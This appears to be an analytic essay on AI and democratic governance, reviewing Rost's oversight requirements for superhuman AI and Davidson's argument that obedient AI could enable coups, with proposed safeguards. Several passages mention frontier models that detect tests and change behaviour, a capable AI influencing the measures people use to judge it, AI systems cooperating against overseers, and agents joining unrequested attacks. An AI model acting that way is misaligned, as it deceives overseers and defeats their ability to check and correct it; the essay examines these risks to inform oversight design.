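Even a government that wants to serve its people needs to know what its AI systems are doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. He tests six requirements on an imaginary AI that far exceeds human abilities and has a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or end the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job.

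| Requirement | What it asks | Finding for the imaginary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people inspect, question and punish it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering in their lives at will? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
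| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can government continue if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Legitimacy could fail even if better tools one day let people see an AI's reasoning, because they might still be unable to follow it. Subsidiarity could fail without anyone breaking a rule. If the AI did its first job well, legislatures might vote to give it another, then another, until they had little left to decide.

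Rost also argues that checks that normally back one another up would weaken together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and choose a replacement. But if nobody can evaluate an AI's work, people cannot assess its reasons, hold it to account or challenge its decisions effectively.

This analysis is almost entirely conceptual. It does not estimate whether such an AI will exist, and it defines the AI's mind as beyond human understanding, so some of the failures follow almost automatically. Rost replies that the same requirements give varied results for existing institutions. That is good evidence that not every arrangement fails them, but it does not show that a real AI's decisions would be impossible to check.

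Checking work is often easier than doing it. A mathematician may be able to verify a proof she could never have found, and passengers can compare airlines' crash records without understanding jet engines. Rost accepts that people might judge an AI by its track record, but thinks a very capable one could influence the measures they use. Track records are also poor guides to rare disasters. An authority with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first decade without one.

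*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), also by Rost, applies the same requirements to six existing arrangements. In one, American courts use software to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The software is simple enough for an outside statistician to assess, so forcing its maker to disclose how it works would solve much of the problem. Disclosure helps less with frontier models, some of which can detect a test and change their behaviour. Across the six arrangements, legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. But Rost made all the ratings himself, and he warns that they cannot separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions. For example, the rules for frontier developers in his sample include the developers' own voluntary promises, which would be weak whatever the technology.

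### Force that needs few people

Rulers have always needed others to use force for them. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Officers later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out and had not obeyed. The legislators voted against martial law within hours. Soldiers sometimes obey such orders, as they did in Beijing in 1989 when they killed protesters, but a leader who needs thousands of soldiers cannot be sure that all of them will obey.

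Davidson, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has argued that AI could remove this check, a danger he discussed in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Soldiers must refuse illegal orders, and officials can question or delay an order for mass surveillance, but developers could build AI systems that obey every instruction. One person might then command a force of drones and robots, and software that does the work of whole ministries. A head of state could use these systems to stay in power, as could a chief executive trying to seize it.

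Suppose a coup needs every participant's help, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. With 500 participants, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7 per cent. With 20, it is 82 per cent. A plotter can also find 20 loyal people much more easily than 500. AI could therefore make a coup much easier without replacing everyone.

The argument holds only if AI can do most military and administrative work and a leader controls it before courts or rivals can react. Present-day drones need people to build, arm and repair them. Opponents might also have capable AI, although they could fall too far behind, as in Forethought's scenario where the first AGI project becomes a world government. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone to try to seize power. It could also happen quickly, which is one reason Davidson considers it the more urgent risk.

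### How exposed each channel is

| Channel | If institutions need people less | If overseers cannot judge AI | If force needs few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters keep their votes but can no longer threaten to strike | Voters rely on AI for evidence about AI | A defeated leader could refuse to leave |
| Agencies | The state may depend on revenue from the companies it regulates | Regulators cannot do their main job | A leader could ignore their orders |
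| Markets | People without wages have little to spend or withhold | Buyers and insurers misjudge risks | Whoever controls the police can take property |
| Treaties | Countries lose influence if others no longer need their workers or customers | Inspectors may miss violations | A dominant state can ignore penalties |

Loss of wages would weaken markets most, because customers' influence depends on their spending. Elections could survive mass unemployment better, because a vote has the same legal weight whether or not the voter has a job. But elections are more vulnerable than markets to obedient AI forces. An election controls a government only if the loser leaves office, and a losing leader could use such forces to stay.

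Expert agencies depend most on being able to judge AI, and many already rely on the industry they regulate for expertise. Treaty inspectors could avoid part of this difficulty if the treaty limited something they could count, such as the number of chips a data centre is running. They can check that number without understanding the model being trained, whereas a treaty that allowed only "safe" models would require them to judge each model's behaviour.

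### Safeguards and their weaknesses

One proposal is to secure people's rights before governments stop needing their work. *Position: Token Taxes* proposes that legislatures tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while lawmakers still have a reason to care about workers. The timing makes sense, but a government that relied on revenue from this tax would depend on AI companies much as Kuwait's depends on oil. Paying the money directly to citizens and then taxing their incomes would give the government more reason to keep their consent.

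Alaska's experience suggests that such a payment could be cut. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Voters then elected a governor who promised full dividends, but the legislature has kept paying less than the original formula would give. A constitutional right to the payment would be harder to cut, but also harder to correct if its drafters had misjudged how AI would change the economy. A ruler could also suspend the constitution, as Kuwait's emir did.

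AI could also help people oversee other AI. Davidson hopes that everyone will have an AI that represents their political interests, and that governments will use AI to learn what citizens want and negotiate faster, which could partly make up for slow legislation. But people would have to know whether to trust their assistants. Comparing assistants from rival developers would help, because an overseer may recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, even if she could not have found it herself. Rost likewise suggests having several AI systems check one another. This works only if the systems do not cooperate against their overseers, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents cooperated in attacks that nobody had asked for.

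Davidson wants AI systems that replace officials to be able to refuse instructions, to help prevent coups. An AI clerk could then reject an illegal surveillance order, as a human clerk should. But whoever wrote the rules for refusal would gain power over everyone else, and a developer could secretly make the systems obey its own staff. A system that refuses orders may also be harder to correct when it is wrong. Publishing the rules, letting courts revise them, and testing independently for hidden loyalties would reduce these dangers. Governments could also require many people to approve any large use of force, though generals would worry that a rival with faster systems might strike first.

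Davidson suggests leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will then understand the problem better and could use AI to solve it. Waiting is reasonable for details such as tax rates, which depend on how much work AI has replaced, but not for rules on who may command AI soldiers and officials. Once a leader has those systems, anyone who wants to change the rules may need that leader's consent.
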